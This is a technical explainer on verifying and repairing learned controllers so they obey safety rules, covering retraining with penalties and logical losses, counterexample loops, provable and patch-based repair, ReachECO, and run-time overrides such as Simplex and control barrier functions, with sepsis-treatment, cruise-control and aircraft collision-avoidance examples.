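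Festor and colleagues also estimated the value of each policy, meaning the total reward it would earn. The median estimate was 99.5 for the original program, 90 for the retrained one and 0 for the clinicians. The first two figures are not directly comparable, because the retrained program's score includes the new penalties, which would lower it even if the program behaved exactly as before. Ignoring discounting, one unsafe decision for every three patients would lower the score by 10 points per patient, about the size of the gap. So the drop from 99.5 to 90 doesn't show whether treatment got worse. Scoring both programs with the original reward would separate the effect of the penalties from any change in treatment. All three values were estimated from records of treatment that doctors chose, and Festor and colleagues caution that such estimates are difficult to make for a policy that chooses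 differently.

The study checked the program only on the recorded data it was trained on, so it doesn't show what the program would recommend for a patient with a new combination of measurements. A proof that the program follows the rules would have to cover every possible state within each scenario, and the 18,929 known violations make that proof impossible. Festor and colleagues describe the original program as a proof of concept that was never meant to be used as is. According to the University of York, the next step was to study how clinicians work with it in a simulated intensive-care unit.

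### Measuring how far a rule is from holding

A logical loss is zero when the rule holds and grows with the size of the violation, whereas a fixed penalty is the same for small and large violations. For a rule of the form "x must be at least y", the usual loss is max(y − x, 0).

In the cruise-control example, the car must stay out of the losing set after each decision. If v′ and p′ are the closing speed and the gap half a second later, the loss is

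L_rule = max(v′²/(2b) − p′, 0)

From v = 20 m/s and p = 41 m, the rule loss L_rule is 4.85 m when the controller brakes at 2 m/s², 0.9 m at 4 m/s², and zero at 4.5 m/s². Training adds λ · L_rule to the ordinary loss and adjusts the weights to lower the sum. Because L_rule falls as braking increases, training pushes the controller to brake harder even when no setting tried so far obeys the rule.

Larger rules combine such terms. For "A and B", engineers can add the two losses, since the sum is zero only if both rules hold. For "A or B", they can take the smaller loss. Different ways of combining losses can affect training differently even when they agree on what counts as a violation. For example, if one loss is in metres and another is in m/s², their sum depends on the units, so engineers have to decide how many metres of one violation are as bad as 1 m/s² of the other.

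Jia, Burden and colleagues (2020), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, used a term of this form to discourage sudden changes in vasopressor dose. Norepinephrine, a common vasopressor, has a half-life of minutes or less, so an abrupt change can quickly send blood pressure too high or too low, and clinicians normally adjust the dose gradually. Jia and colleagues trained a neural network, on the same hospital database that Festor and colleagues later used, to choose among five vasopressor levels with typical doses of 0, 0.04, 0.135, 0.27 and 0.786 µg/kg/min. They counted how many of 2,160 test patients would have their dose jump between zero and the highest level in a single step.

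The original network made that jump for 756 patients (35%), compared with 57 (2.6%) for the clinicians. Jia and colleagues made two changes. They gave the network a new input, the change from the previous dose, and they added this term to the loss:

λ · max(|Δ| − 0.75, 0)

where Δ is the recommended dose minus the previous one. The retrained network made the jump for 170 patients (7.9%). That is a reduction of more than three quarters, but still about three times the clinicians' figure.

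Jia and colleagues added the loss term and the new input together, so their results don't show how much each contributed. The recommended dose is whichever of the five levels scores highest, so a tiny change in the weights usually leaves Δ unchanged. As written, the loss term therefore gives training almost no information about how to adjust the weights. The new input may account for most of the improvement, since a network can't easily avoid sudden changes if it has no information about the change.

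The threshold also misses large changes that fall just below it. A jump from 0.04 to 0.786 is a change of 0.746, just under the limit of 0.75, so it incurs no penalty and isn't included in the count of 170. Jia and colleagues report that the largest dose changes were smaller overall after retraining, so the network probably didn't just switch to the slightly smaller jump. Designers can guard against such a switch by checking which actions fall just inside a threshold before they train against it.

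Retraining also removed about three quarters of the original network's estimated lead over the clinicians. The safer network's estimated reward was 8.07, compared with 10.9 for the original network and 7.16 for the clinicians. These figures should be on the same scale because the penalty here is in the loss, not the reward. Festor and colleagues see no real trade-off between safety and performance in their own study, but these figures suggest a considerable one.

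A follow-up paper, *Safety-Driven Design of Machine Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (Jia, Lawton and colleagues, 2021), presents a workflow in which the doctor proposes a dose before seeing the network's recommendation and then makes the final decision. If the network still made a recommendation that broke the rule, a doctor who had already considered the case would see it before it could affect the patient.

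### Training on counterexamples in a loop

Penalties and logical losses act only on the states that come up in training. If the network never encounters a closing speed of 20 m/s at a gap of 41 m, neither method corrects what it does there. A verifier can supply the missing states. Boetius, Leue and Sutter (2023), in *A Robust Optimisation Perspective on Counterexample-Guided Repair of Neural Networks*, analyse the resulting loop:

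1. The verifier searches the permitted inputs for one that breaks the rule. If it proves that there is none, the loop ends.
2. The engineers add the counterexample to a list.
3. Training looks for the weights that perform best on the original task while obeying the rule at every input on the list.
4. The new network goes back to the verifier.

If the controller learns by imitation, the engineers also need a correct action for each counterexample, such as "brake fully" for the cruise control. If it learns by trial and reward, they can start extra simulated runs from the counterexamples.

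This loop may never end, but if it does, the verifier has proved that the controller obeys the rule, which is a guarantee that penalties alone can't provide. Boetius and colleagues also show that the final network is at least locally optimal, meaning that no small change to its weights would improve its performance without breaking the rule.

In one of their examples, a model has one adjustable number, θ, and outputs θ − x for any input x between 0 and 1. The rule is that the output must never be negative, so θ has to be at least 1. Training starts with θ at 0 and raises it only as far as each counterexample requires. If the verifier returns the worst counterexample, x = 1, training raises θ to 1 and the loop ends after one correction. But many verifiers stop at the first counterexample they find. If such a verifier returns 1/6, then 1/4, then 3/10, and continues in shrinking steps towards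 1/2, θ never gets past 1/2 and the loop runs forever.

For some simple models, the loop of checking and retraining always ends if the verifier returns the worst counterexample each time. In a linear model whose permitted inputs form a region with flat sides, the worst counterexample always lies at one of the region's finitely many corners, so the loop must end. The same argument applies to a single ReLU, the on-off unit from which the ACAS Xu networks are built. In a full network, however, the worst input can lie anywhere inside the region and can move whenever the weights change. Boetius and colleagues prove that the loop can run forever if the inputs are unbounded, because each correction can push the next counterexample further out. They could not establish whether the loop always ends for neural networks with bounded inputs, a case that covers the ACAS Xu rules and most practical ones.

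In the experiments, which repaired networks for tasks including ACAS Xu and handwritten digit recognition, stopping at the first counterexample caused no visible trouble. Searching for the worst counterexample often reduced the number of rounds, but each search took so much longer that stopping at the first was usually faster overall on these two tasks. Starting with a falsifier made the digit repairs faster still.

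The verifier still has to make the final check, because falsifiers miss violations. When Amir and colleagues tested both on robot controllers, a common search-based falsifier found 1,421 collision violations, while a verifier found 2,126.

The loop can also fail because no setting of the weights satisfies the rule. Boetius and colleagues tested this on 100 small linear models used to look up entries in a database, with a rule that limited the lookup error. Because the models were linear, the researchers could use a method that finds a valid repair whenever one exists. It repaired 72 models, so the other 28 were too simple to obey the rule. Two existing counterexample loops repaired 58 and 30 of the 100 models, so a loop can also stall when a valid repair exists.

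### Training against certified bounds

The loop corrects one input at a time. Engineers can instead train on whole ranges of inputs, using interval arithmetic to calculate bounds on the network's output. They start with a lower and an upper bound for each input, then calculate the bounds for each layer in turn. The final bounds contain every output the network can produce for those inputs.

Suppose the rule requires braking of at least 4.5 m/s² throughout a region of states, and the calculation gives a lower bound ℓ on the braking there. Training then reduces max(4.5 − ℓ, 0). If this reaches zero, the rule holds at every state in the region, including states absent from training. An ordinary logical loss of zero shows only that the rule holds at the states where the loss was measured.

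Like the boxes around reachable states, these bounds can be too wide, and cutting the input range into slices tightens them. If the bounds are loose, training may sacrifice performance to correct violations that aren't real. But training with these bounds also favours networks that are easy to check, which may be why the ARCH-COMP26 robot controller trained on sets of states was much quicker to verify than the one trained on single points.

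*Canopy* applies this idea to congestion control, which is also Aurora's task. The system builds on Orca, a learned program that adjusts the congestion window, the amount of data a sender may have in transit at once. An expert would expect Orca not to enlarge the window when data has been waiting in long queues for several steps, and not to shrink it when the queues have been nearly empty.

At each training step, the verifier takes the range of delays covered by a rule, cuts it into five slices and bounds the resulting change in the window. The controller earns a score equal to the fraction of the output range that the rule allows. Suppose the rule forbids shrinking the window and the bounds run from −2 to 6. Three quarters of that range is allowed, so the score is 0.75. A plain pass-or-fail verdict would give zero here and no credit for getting closer. The total reward is

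(1 − λ) · R + λ · R_verifier

where R is Orca's usual reward, R_verifier is the accumulated score and λ is the weight given to the rules. The developers of Canopy chose λ = 0.25 for their main tests.

They tested the first version of the system on 22 simulated network connections, four of which replayed recordings of real ones. At each time step, they divided the delay range into 50 slices and tried to certify each one. For the long-queue rule, they certified 54–69% of the slices on average, compared with 24–44% for the original Orca. For the short-queue rule, they certified 67–75%, compared with 14–43% for Orca. All 50 slices passed at between 50% and about 70% of the time steps, depending on the rule and the type of connection.

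The retrained controller was much better but still far from fully certified. An uncertified slice isn't necessarily a violation, since the bounds may just be loose. Even a complete certificate covers only changes in the delays, with the other inputs fixed at the values observed at that moment. It also covers only a single decision, not a sequence.

In ordinary use, the controller's 95th-percentile delay was 7–38% lower than Orca's on connections with small buffers and 29–78% lower on those with large ones. The main drawback was on highly variable connections with large buffers, where the controller used 7.5% less of the available capacity. Raising λ, the weight on the rules, from 0.25 to 0.75 cut delays by another 42% but reduced the use of capacity by about 10%, so someone again has to choose that weight. Training also slowed from 29.6 rounds per second to 6.2.

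The developers trained a second version of the controller to tolerate measurement errors. Its rule was that if the measured delay is off by up to 5%, the window should change by at most 1%. All 50 slices passed at 44–70% of time steps, compared with under 5% for Orca. When the developers added random errors of up to 5% to the measured delay, Orca's use of capacity fell by up to 18%, while the retrained controller's fell by at most 2%.

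### Training many controllers and keeping those that pass

Training starts from random weights and tries random actions, so controllers with the same average score can behave differently in rare states, as the copies of Aurora did. Designers can therefore train many controllers, verify all of them and keep the ones that obey the rules.

Amir and colleagues did this for a small wheeled robot that has to reach a target without a map. Its network has only two hidden layers of 16 neurons. It reads seven distance sensors, along with the direction and distance of the target, and chooses between moving forward, turning left and turning right. The reward already included a penalty for collisions:

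r = 3 · (d_before − d_after) − 0.001

where d is the distance to the target, with an extra point for arriving and a point subtracted for hitting an obstacle. Amir and colleagues used three training algorithms (DDQN, Reinforce and PPO) and kept 260 controllers from each. All 780 had reached the target in at least 96% of training runs.

The check covered six rules. Under three of them, the robot must not drive into an obstacle straight ahead, slightly to the left or slightly to the right when it could turn away. Under the other three, it must not turn on the spot forever, either by alternating between left and right or by making full circles in either direction.

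| Result, out of 260 controllers per algorithm | DDQN | Reinforce | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can cause at least one type of collision | 260 | 256 | 236 |
| Can get stuck alternating left and right | 260 | 145 | 214 |
| Passed the check on all six rules | 0 | 0 | 2 |

Only two of the 780 controllers passed, although all of them had trained with a collision penalty and had almost perfect success rates. Amir and colleagues confirmed on a physical robot that controllers they had rejected misbehaved. The two that passed were not equally useful. One needed twice as much distance from an obstacle as the other before it would move forward, so it would tend to take longer routes or fail to reach a target near a wall.

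If engineers test 780 controllers in simulation and keep the best one, it may have scored well by luck. Selecting by proof avoids this problem, because a proof that a controller obeys a rule is just as strong no matter how many candidates were checked before it. This advantage applies only when the verifier finishes, and 9.6% of the queries in this study timed out, all of them about turning in full circles.

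The method works only if some candidates pass, and it takes a lot of training and checking when few do. At the rate in this study, engineers would have to train and check 390 controllers for each one that passes, or 130 using PPO alone. That is realistic for a network with 32 hidden neurons, but not for one that takes weeks to train. The method also can't help if the reward favours breaking the rule, because every candidate will then tend to learn the same fault.

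### When other behaviour gets worse

Retraining changes the whole controller, so it can undo something the controller had already learned. Amir and colleagues measured how often this happened. For each algorithm, they trained from 52 random starting points and saved five controllers at different stages from each, giving 260. For the two rules about turning in full circles, they then counted the cases where an earlier controller obeyed a rule and a later one from the same starting point broke it. There were 21 with DDQN, 10 with Reinforce and one with PPO. PPO probably had so few because it limits how much each update can change the policy.

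The success rate stayed high throughout and showed none of these reversals. The tests of Canopy similarly showed that the original Orca's ordinary reward rose during training while its score on the expert rules fell, so more training with the same reward would have made the violations worse.

Retraining changed the sepsis networks in ways that nobody had specifically asked for. Jia and colleagues added a rule only about sudden jumps, but the share of time steps at which the network recommended any vasopressor also fell, from 38% to 24%. The clinicians' figure was 15%, so the drop may be an improvement, but it affects many patients who were never at risk of a sudden jump. The retrained AI Clinician, by contrast, recommended low doses of vasopressor more often than before, possibly to correct untreated low blood pressure.

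Designers can limit the damage from retraining by saving controllers throughout the process and checking each one against every rule, including those the original obeyed. If a later controller breaks a rule that an earlier one obeyed, they can go back to the earlier one. They can also compare the old and new controllers' actions on a large sample of ordinary states and show the biggest differences to an expert, since some changes may affect behaviour that no written rule covers.

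## Repairing only the part that breaks the rule

Local repair tries to correct a violation without disturbing the rest of the controller, which retraining can disturb. How easy this is depends on how the controller is built. Some controllers store each action separately, so engineers can edit one without changing the others. In an ordinary neural network, each weight affects the output for many inputs, so correcting the output for one input can make the outputs for others wrong.

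### Editing a decision tree for heating and cooling

A decision tree picks an action through a series of yes-or-no comparisons, such as "is the room below 19 °C?". Each answer leads to another comparison or to a leaf, which holds the action. *Go Beyond Black-box Policies* (An, Ding and Du, 2024) builds such trees to control a building's temperature. Every 15 minutes, the tree uses the room temperature, the number of occupants and four weather measurements to pick a setpoint, the target temperature for the heating and cooling system.

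The trees imitate a learned controller that tries random sequences of setpoints in a model of the building and uses the best one it finds. Its choices vary so much that, under identical weather, it had more than a 10% chance of choosing 15 °C at a given moment and more than a 10% chance of choosing 22 °C. An and colleagues ran it repeatedly on situations resembling the building's past data, kept its most frequent choice for each, and fitted a tree to the results. The tree always gives the same setpoint for the same input, which makes it much easier to check.

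In winter, the comfort range is 20 to 23.5 °C. Two rules apply when the room is outside it:

- If the room is too cold, the setpoint must be above the room temperature.
- If the room is too warm, the setpoint must be below the room temperature.

The rules set the direction of the correction, and the controller chooses its size. If a room is only half a degree too warm and the weather is cooling it quickly, the lowest possible setpoint could make it too cold by the next decision.

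Only one path leads to each leaf, so a program can combine the comparisons along that path to find the leaf's box, the range of each input that the leaf handles. Suppose a leaf handles rooms between 17 and 19 °C and has a setpoint of 18 °C. It breaks the first rule whenever the room is at 18 °C or above. The program replaces the setpoint with the middle of the comfort range, about 22 °C in winter. That value is higher than any temperature that is too cold and lower than any that is too warm, so the same edit works for every failing leaf. The other leaves don't change.

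However, the published pseudocode checks a leaf only if the leaf's whole box lies outside the comfort range. It would skip a leaf that handles rooms from 19 to 21 °C, even though that leaf also sets the temperature for rooms that are too cold. Engineers could fix this by splitting such leaves at 20 °C before checking them.

An and colleagues simulated a five-zone building in January. The tree for Pittsburgh had 599 leaves, and none failed the check. The tree for Tucson had 1,646 leaves, of which 88 failed, all on the rule for cold rooms. The repair doesn't guarantee comfort, because the two rules don't cover rooms that are already comfortable. Whether those rooms stay comfortable depends on the weather, so An and colleagues could only use sampling to estimate how often they do. In both cities, about 95% were still comfortable at the next decision.

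The trees saved 149.6 kWh over the month in Pittsburgh and 71.8 kWh in Tucson, compared with the building's standard controller. The best earlier learned controller saved 129.6 and 32.5 kWh. An and colleagues report a 68.4% increase in savings, which is the average of a 15% increase in Pittsburgh and a 121% increase in Tucson. The increase in total savings across both cities is 37%. They also report a 14.8% improvement in comfort.

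These gains are for whole trees, so they don't isolate the effect of the edits. The Pittsburgh tree had no edits, and the study doesn't report how the Tucson tree performed before its 88 edits. Simulating the Tucson tree with and without the edits would show how much they changed its performance.

### Changing the weights of a neural network

A network built from ReLUs, the on-off units described earlier, also divides its inputs into regions. As long as every ReLU keeps its setting, the output is a linear function of the inputs. Inputs that share the same settings form a linear region, which plays much the same role as a leaf's box. But all the regions depend on the same weights, so changing one weight can alter the output in many regions and move the borders between them.

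Provable repair means finding the smallest change to a network that makes a rule hold for every input in a given set. The size of the change can be measured in the weights or in the outputs, and the two measures can differ widely.

In *Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks*, Sotoudeh and Thakur (2021) minimise the change in the weights. This is difficult mainly because each weight affects both the output and which ReLUs are on. Their method separates these effects by using two copies of the network. The first copy stays fixed and determines which ReLUs are on, and the second uses those settings to compute the output. If engineers change only one layer of the second copy, the output depends linearly on the change. The rule then becomes a list of linear inequalities, and a standard solver can find the smallest change that satisfies them all.

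One of their examples has a single input, x. The network outputs −x when x is between 0 and 1, and −1 when x is between 1 and 2. The rule is that the output must stay between −0.8 and −0.4 for every x from 0.5 to 1.5, so the network breaks it once x exceeds 0.8. The output follows a straight line on each side of x = 1, so it is enough to enforce the rule at 0.5, 1 and 1.5. If δ is the change to one particular weight, the outputs at those points become

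−0.5 − 0.5δ, −1 − δ and −1 − 1.5δ

With δ = −0.2, the outputs are −0.4, −0.8 and −0.7. The rule now holds for every x from 0.5 to 1.5, and no smaller change to that layer would achieve this. But the repair also affects inputs that the rule doesn't cover. At x = 2, the output rises from −1 to −0.6, a bigger change than at any point inside the range.

When the solver finds no solution, it has proved that no change to that layer of the second copy can work. Retraining can't prove this, because a failed run might have succeeded with other settings.

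Sotoudeh and Thakur used the method on the ACAS Xu network that broke the "weak left" rule. The rule covers a region of a five-dimensional input space, but for a network of this size they could compute linear regions in only two dimensions, so they repaired ten flat slices that contained violations. They also had to simplify the rule, which allows either "clear of conflict" or "weak left". Linear inequalities can't express "or", so they required whichever of the two the original network had scored higher.

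The solver proved that no layer except the last could be repaired. In the last layer, it found a repair that satisfies the rule throughout all ten slices, and the whole process took 21 seconds. Sotoudeh and Thakur then tested the repaired network on 5,466 counterexamples from outside those slices and on 5,466 inputs that the original network had handled correctly. They compared it with fine-tuning, which trains the existing network further on points sampled from the slices:

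| Result | Provable repair | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Other counterexamples still wrong | 290 | 216 |
| Correct inputs that became wrong | 0 | 650 |
| Rule holds on the ten slices | proved | no |

Fine-tuning corrected slightly more of the other counterexamples but made the network considerably worse elsewhere. Even on the points used for fine-tuning, errors rose from 3 to 181. Provable repair did much better overall, but the repaired network still breaks the rule in at least 290 known cases. The proof covers only ten flat slices of a five-dimensional space, which have no volume in that space, so it covers almost none of the situations the rule applies to.

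### Adding a patch

Fu and Li (2021), in *Sound and Complete Neural Network Repair with Minimality and Locality Guarantees*, present REASSURE, which leaves the original weights unchanged and adds the output of a small second network, the patch, to the original network's output. One part of the patch computes a correction for the linear region that contains the counterexample. The other part equals 1 inside that region and falls quickly to 0 outside it, which switches the correction off everywhere else.

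In their example, the network has two inputs between 0 and 1, and its output must stay between 0 and 2. In one region, the output is 3x₁ + x₂ − 1, which reaches 3 at the corner (1, 1), so the correction has to lower it by at least 1 there. At another corner, (0.2, 0.4), the output is already 0 and must not fall. Adding 0.25 − 1.25x₁ lowers the output by exactly 1 at the first corner and leaves it unchanged at the second. The corrected output also stays within the limits at the region's other two corners and, because it is linear, everywhere between them.

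(For this example, the paper itself gives the correction −0.5x₁ − 0.5x₂. That would push the output at (0.2, 0.4) down to −0.3, which breaks the rule. It looks like a slip in the illustration, because the method requires the corrected output to obey the rule throughout the region.)

Fu and Li prove that a patch always exists and that it makes the rule hold throughout the repaired region, including at faulty inputs nobody has found. Regions that don't touch the repaired one keep exactly the same outputs. The correction fades out across a thin rim around the repaired region, and if it fades steeply enough, no neighbouring region that obeyed the rule will start to break it. No other repair that is linear on the region has a smaller maximum effect on the output.

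A patch fixes only the regions that engineers identify. To make the controller follow the rule everywhere, they have to find every region where it breaks the rule, and a large network can have an enormous number of regions.

Fu and Li compared REASSURE with Sotoudeh and Thakur's method on a simpler network related to ACAS Xu, with three inputs and five hidden layers of 25 neurons. The rule was that the network should advise "strong right" when an intruder is near and approaching from the left. The network had 87 faulty regions, and both methods repaired them all. REASSURE took 2.5 seconds and lowered accuracy only from 97.9% to 97.8%. The other method took 26 seconds and lowered it to 85.6%. When Fu and Li repaired only 20 or 50 of the regions, Sotoudeh and Thakur's weight changes also caused violations in 8% of the regions that had obeyed the mirror-image rule for intruders on the right,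 while REASSURE caused none.

Patches make the network larger, though. Each one added 66 parameters on average, so 87 patches add about 5,700 to a network that started with about 3,000. Sotoudeh and Thakur's method doubles the number of parameters once, however many regions it repairs. REASSURE is therefore best suited to networks with only a few faulty regions.

Retraining can match REASSURE's average accuracy if the original training data is available. In a test on handwritten digits, Fu and Li corrected 100 misread images. REASSURE and retraining on the original data both raised accuracy from 98% to 99%, whereas fine-tuning without that data lowered it to about 82%. Retraining changed the network's outputs on ordinary images more than REASSURE did, which may not matter for a digit reader but matters more for a controller that engineers have already verified against other rules.

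### Why controllers are harder to repair

Both methods start from inputs whose desired outputs someone has already specified. A closed-loop violation doesn't supply that information, because it shows where a run ended up but not which decision was wrong.

Santa Cruz, Ferlez and Shoukry (2021), in *Safe-by-Repair*, take a first step towards closed-loop repair. They start with a controller that engineers have verified for some set of starting states, plus one counterexample outside that set. The repair has to correct the counterexample without losing the existing guarantee. They warn that repeated retraining can cycle, with each round satisfying one rule by breaking another. Their controllers are designed so that each linear function has its own weights, which lets engineers correct the faulty function separately. The engineers must still ensure that the network uses the corrected function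 at the counterexample.

This method assumes that the faulty action leads to a forbidden state at the next step, which isn't true of the gentle braking in the cruise-control example. A one-step repair would act only when the cars were about to touch, too late for any amount of braking to prevent a collision.

One-step repair is enough if experts can calculate the losing set, because engineers can then treat every state in it as forbidden. But few systems have as simple a formula for this set as the cruise control does, and Kresse and colleagues note that computing the set exactly can be intractable.

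Other methods examine whole runs. Most of them, including STLGym and a 2025 method called ISAR, fine-tune the controller, so the designers learn only afterwards whether the result is safe. According to Kresse and colleagues, an earlier method that searches directly for better actions guarantees a correction only for the run it analysed.

### ReachECO

Kresse and colleagues designed ReachECO to repair all runs from a set of starting states. It works on controllers that divide the state space into a finite number of cells and take one fixed action in each, like the leaves of the heating tree. Their experiments use Differentiable Weightless Controllers (DWCs). Engineers train a DWC like a neural network, but it rounds each input to a fixed set of levels and then computes with small lookup tables instead of multiplications. Because the verifier can read each cell's exact action, it only has to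 approximate the motion of the plant, not the controller. Changing the action in one cell also leaves every other cell unchanged.

The procedure has five steps:

1. **Check forwards.** The program starts with all the permitted starting states and encloses the reachable states in boxes, one decision at a time. It stops when a box can lead to a forbidden state or to one already known to be losing.
2. **Try other actions.** For each failing box, it looks for an action that avoids the violation. An action counts as safe only if every box it can lead to also has a safe action, for as many decisions ahead as the search requires.
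3. **Go back a step.** If no action works, the program returns to the previous box in the run and searches again from there, looking one decision further ahead. If every action from a box leads into the losing set, it adds that box to the set so that later searches can stop there.
4. **Combine the repairs.** Once every failure has at least one safe alternative, a constraint solver chooses one action per cell so that all the repairs work together. It prefers actions close to the original ones.
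5. **Check again.** The program resumes the forward check from the earliest decision that the changes affect.

In the cruise-control example, the forward check would fail when the cars touch. Braking fully one, two or three decisions earlier doesn't prevent the crash. The search has to go back about six decisions, to the 41 m gap, where full braking leaves 1 m to spare, and the repair changes the action there.

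The repairs can conflict because each cell has only one action. For example, repairing one run may require the car to steer left in a cell where repairing another requires it to steer right. The solver first looks for a different safe continuation for either run. If no combination works, ReachECO goes back another step in one of the runs, where the two may be in different cells. If it reaches the starting states without resolving the conflict, it returns "unknown".

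For a DWC, the final patch is a small circuit that detects the repaired cells and adds a stored correction to the controller's output. The correction is exactly zero in all other cells, with no border region where it fades out as in REASSURE's patch. The patch resembles a run-time override that acts only in a fixed list of cells, but it needs no separate backup controller and does no safety calculations during operation.

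Kresse and colleagues prove three theorems about this procedure:

- **Soundness.** If ReachECO returns a repaired controller, no run from the permitted starting states enters a forbidden state within the checked number of decisions. If the set of reachable states stops growing during the check, the guarantee has no time limit.
- **Termination.** The procedure always ends, either with a repaired controller or with "unknown". There are finitely many cells and actions, and each new repair constraint rules out the controller that just failed. The loop of checking and retraining has no such guarantee.
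- **Completeness.** If the search tries every action and some controller would pass the check, ReachECO finds one that passes.

The completeness theorem is of little practical use, because trying every action usually takes too long. The theorems also don't guarantee that the repair is the smallest possible. Finding the smallest one is computationally hard, so the solver stops after 60 seconds and returns the best repair it has found.

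### Cruise control: comparing four kinds of repair

Kresse and colleagues tested ReachECO on a cruise control that follows a lead car moving at constant speed and makes ten decisions a second. The permitted starting states cover gaps of up to 100 m and about 96% of the recoverable states in which the car is closing in on the lead car. The model allows accelerations of up to 100 m/s², roughly ten times gravity. No road car can brake that hard, so the results are useful for comparing methods but don't show how a realistic vehicle would behave.

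Five trained DWCs crashed in 12% to 33% of simulated runs. ReachECO repaired all five and proved that the repaired controllers would never crash from the permitted starting states. The average reward rose from 2,434 to 3,861 because it includes a large penalty for collisions.

For comparison, Kresse and colleagues built repair loops from existing tools. Two were supervised, one using the DWCs and the other using ordinary ReLU networks. Both repeatedly checked and retrained the controller, with full braking as the correct action for each counterexample, and mixed in 100,000 examples of safe behaviour so that the controller wouldn't forget it. STLGym fine-tuned a ReLU network with a reward equal to the smallest gap so far in the run, divided by 100.

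| Method | Losing set given? | Certificate | Time | States with changed action | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReachECO | yes | yes | 2 s | 8.2% | 0.036 |
| Supervised fine-tuning, DWC | yes | yes | 25 s | 96.9% | 0.324 |
| Supervised fine-tuning, ReLU | yes | yes | 29 min | 47.8% | 0.036 |
| REASSURE, ReLU | yes | no | 88 s | 1.2% | 0.003 |
| ReachECO, full braking only | no | yes | 19 s | 12.6% | 0.057 |
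| STLGym, ReLU | no | no | 47 s | 41.4% | 0.151 |

The average change is measured on a scale from −1 (full acceleration) to 1 (full braking). Times include verification, except for the two methods without a certificate.

On DWCs, the comparison between ReachECO and fine-tuning is the cleanest, because both methods started from the same controllers and had the same information. Both ended with a certificate, but fine-tuning greatly changed the action in almost every state, despite the 100,000 examples of safe behaviour. On the ReLU networks, fine-tuning changed the action in nearly half the states. It made more changes than ReachECO, but they were smaller, so the average change was no bigger.

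REASSURE changed the least, but that result comes from a single network, which crashed in 12.7% of runs before the repair. The DWCs crashed in about 25% on average, so they had more to repair. The patched network has no certificate because the verifier doesn't support networks with that kind of patch, so the missing certificate isn't evidence that the network was unsafe. This can still be an obstacle in practice, because engineers can't get a closed-loop proof for a patch that no available tool can check.

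STLGym failed more clearly. Kresse and colleagues fine-tuned the network five times and tested each run at ten stages of training. At every stage, they found crashes from starting states close to the losing set. In some runs, the reward also dropped sharply.

Knowing the losing set makes ReachECO much faster. With gaps of up to 30 m, it took 163 seconds on average without recording losing states, 29 seconds when it recorded them during the search, and 3 seconds when it had the exact set from the start. The difference is large because the search grows very quickly with the number of decisions it has to look ahead. Kresse and colleagues allowed 11 accelerations per decision, and gaps of up to 100 m required looking at least 11 decisions ahead, which gives at least 11¹¹, or about 285 billion, sequences. They made the search manageable by trying only full braking. That works for a cruise control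 because full braking is always the safest action, but many systems have no such action.

### Spacecraft docking and a car among obstacles

Kresse and colleagues also trained three DWCs for the spacecraft-docking benchmark, which the ARCH-COMP tools could not settle. They certified all three for a larger set of starting states than the competition uses. The proofs cover every run until docking, which took more than 850 decisions. Each proof took between 15 minutes and just over an hour.

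The first controller had broken no rule in 1,000 simulated runs, but ReachECO still had to change five cells before certifying it. The second needed no changes. The third broke the benchmark's speed limit in about a quarter of its simulated runs, and ReachECO changed 3,309 cells, less than 0.001% of the total.

ReachECO certified controllers other than the competition's own network, which remains uncertified. The second DWC passed without any repair, which suggests that the type of controller accounts for much of the success.

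A small change in behaviour can also need a lot of hardware. The patch for the third docking controller took about 6,400 lookup tables, roughly three times as many as the 2,048 in the controller's own layers. Without the forward check, a simpler patch would have covered every cell from which the craft could break the limit, whether or not a run ever gets there, and needed at least 120,000 tables.

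In the last test, a car had to steer around two obstacles to reach a goal. The original controller had no collisions in 1,000 simulated runs, but the forward check reported a possible collision at the third decision. ReachECO changed 39 cells in 42 seconds, and the new controller passed. Some of those cells lay in areas that the simulated runs rarely visited. Kresse and colleagues can't say whether the original controller had a rare fault there or the alarm was false.

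That uncertainty matters less with a local repair than with retraining. ReachECO left the rest of the controller unchanged, so at worst it changed 39 cells unnecessarily. When engineers can't tell whether a violation is real, a small local repair is a reasonable way to get a certificate if an expert finds the new actions acceptable.

All three systems are small, with two to four state variables. Kresse and colleagues regard scaling to larger ones as the most important remaining challenge, since verification and the search for repairs become harder as variables are added. For each system, they also had to work out separately how to enclose the plant's motion. ReachECO can't directly repair an ordinary neural network, because such a network has no cells with fixed actions. A team that already has one would first have to train a new controller of a suitable type, which is a much bigger change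 than a local repair.

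## Overriding the controller while it runs

Engineers can add a run-time override to any controller, including the ordinary neural networks that ReachECO can't repair. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) points out that such an override doesn't depend on the policy, so the network can be far too large to verify. The guarantee depends instead on the override and its model of the environment, both of which have to stay correct for as long as the machine operates.

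### What the override has to check

In the cruise-control example, the car is closing at 20 m/s with a gap of 41 m, and the network brakes at 2 m/s². Suppose engineers add a filter that blocks an action only if the cars would touch before the next decision, half a second later. Braking at 2 m/s² until then leaves a gap of 31.25 m, so the filter allows it. If the network keeps braking at that rate, the filter allows the next three actions too. It first intervenes with 5 m left and a closing speed of 16 m/s. Full braking from there still ends in a collision at about 14 m/s.

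A better filter checks whether the next state lies in the losing set. Here it does, so this filter rejects the action. Braking at u m/s² for half a second leaves a gap of 31 + u/8 and a closing speed of 20 − u/2. The smallest u that keeps the car out of the losing set therefore satisfies

31 + u/8 = (20 − u/2)² / 10

which gives about 4.5 m/s². The filter raises the braking to that value and otherwise leaves the network in charge.

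This is the smallest possible correction, and it leaves no margin. The car is now on the edge of the losing set, so it has to brake fully for the next three and a half seconds, until it matches the other car's speed with no gap between them. In practice, engineers would add a few metres to the rule.

### Simplex: handing over to a trusted controller

The Simplex architecture has a learned controller, a simpler fallback controller that engineers trust, and a monitor that switches between them. Lui Sha and colleagues developed it in the 1990s so that engineers could try new control software on a running machine. The monitor must switch to the fallback while the fallback can still recover.

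In the basic design, the monitor checks only the current state, so it has to allow for the worst action the network could take next. Suppose the network can accelerate at up to 2 m/s². In half a second, this closes the gap by 10.25 m and raises the closing speed from 20 to 21 m/s. Stopping from that speed takes another 44.1 m. The monitor therefore has to switch to full braking when the gap falls below about 54 m, even if the network was about to brake hard enough on its own.

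### Control barrier functions

A control barrier function lets the override correct the action gradually. Engineers choose a function h of the state that is at least zero in the states they want to allow and negative elsewhere. An action passes if

dh/dt ≥ −γ · h

where dh/dt is the rate at which h would change under that action, and γ is a positive constant. Far from the boundary, h is large and may fall quickly. At the boundary h is zero, so it may not fall at all. The function is valid only if every allowed state has at least one available action that meets the condition. (The general form replaces γ · h with any increasing function of h that is zero when h is zero.)

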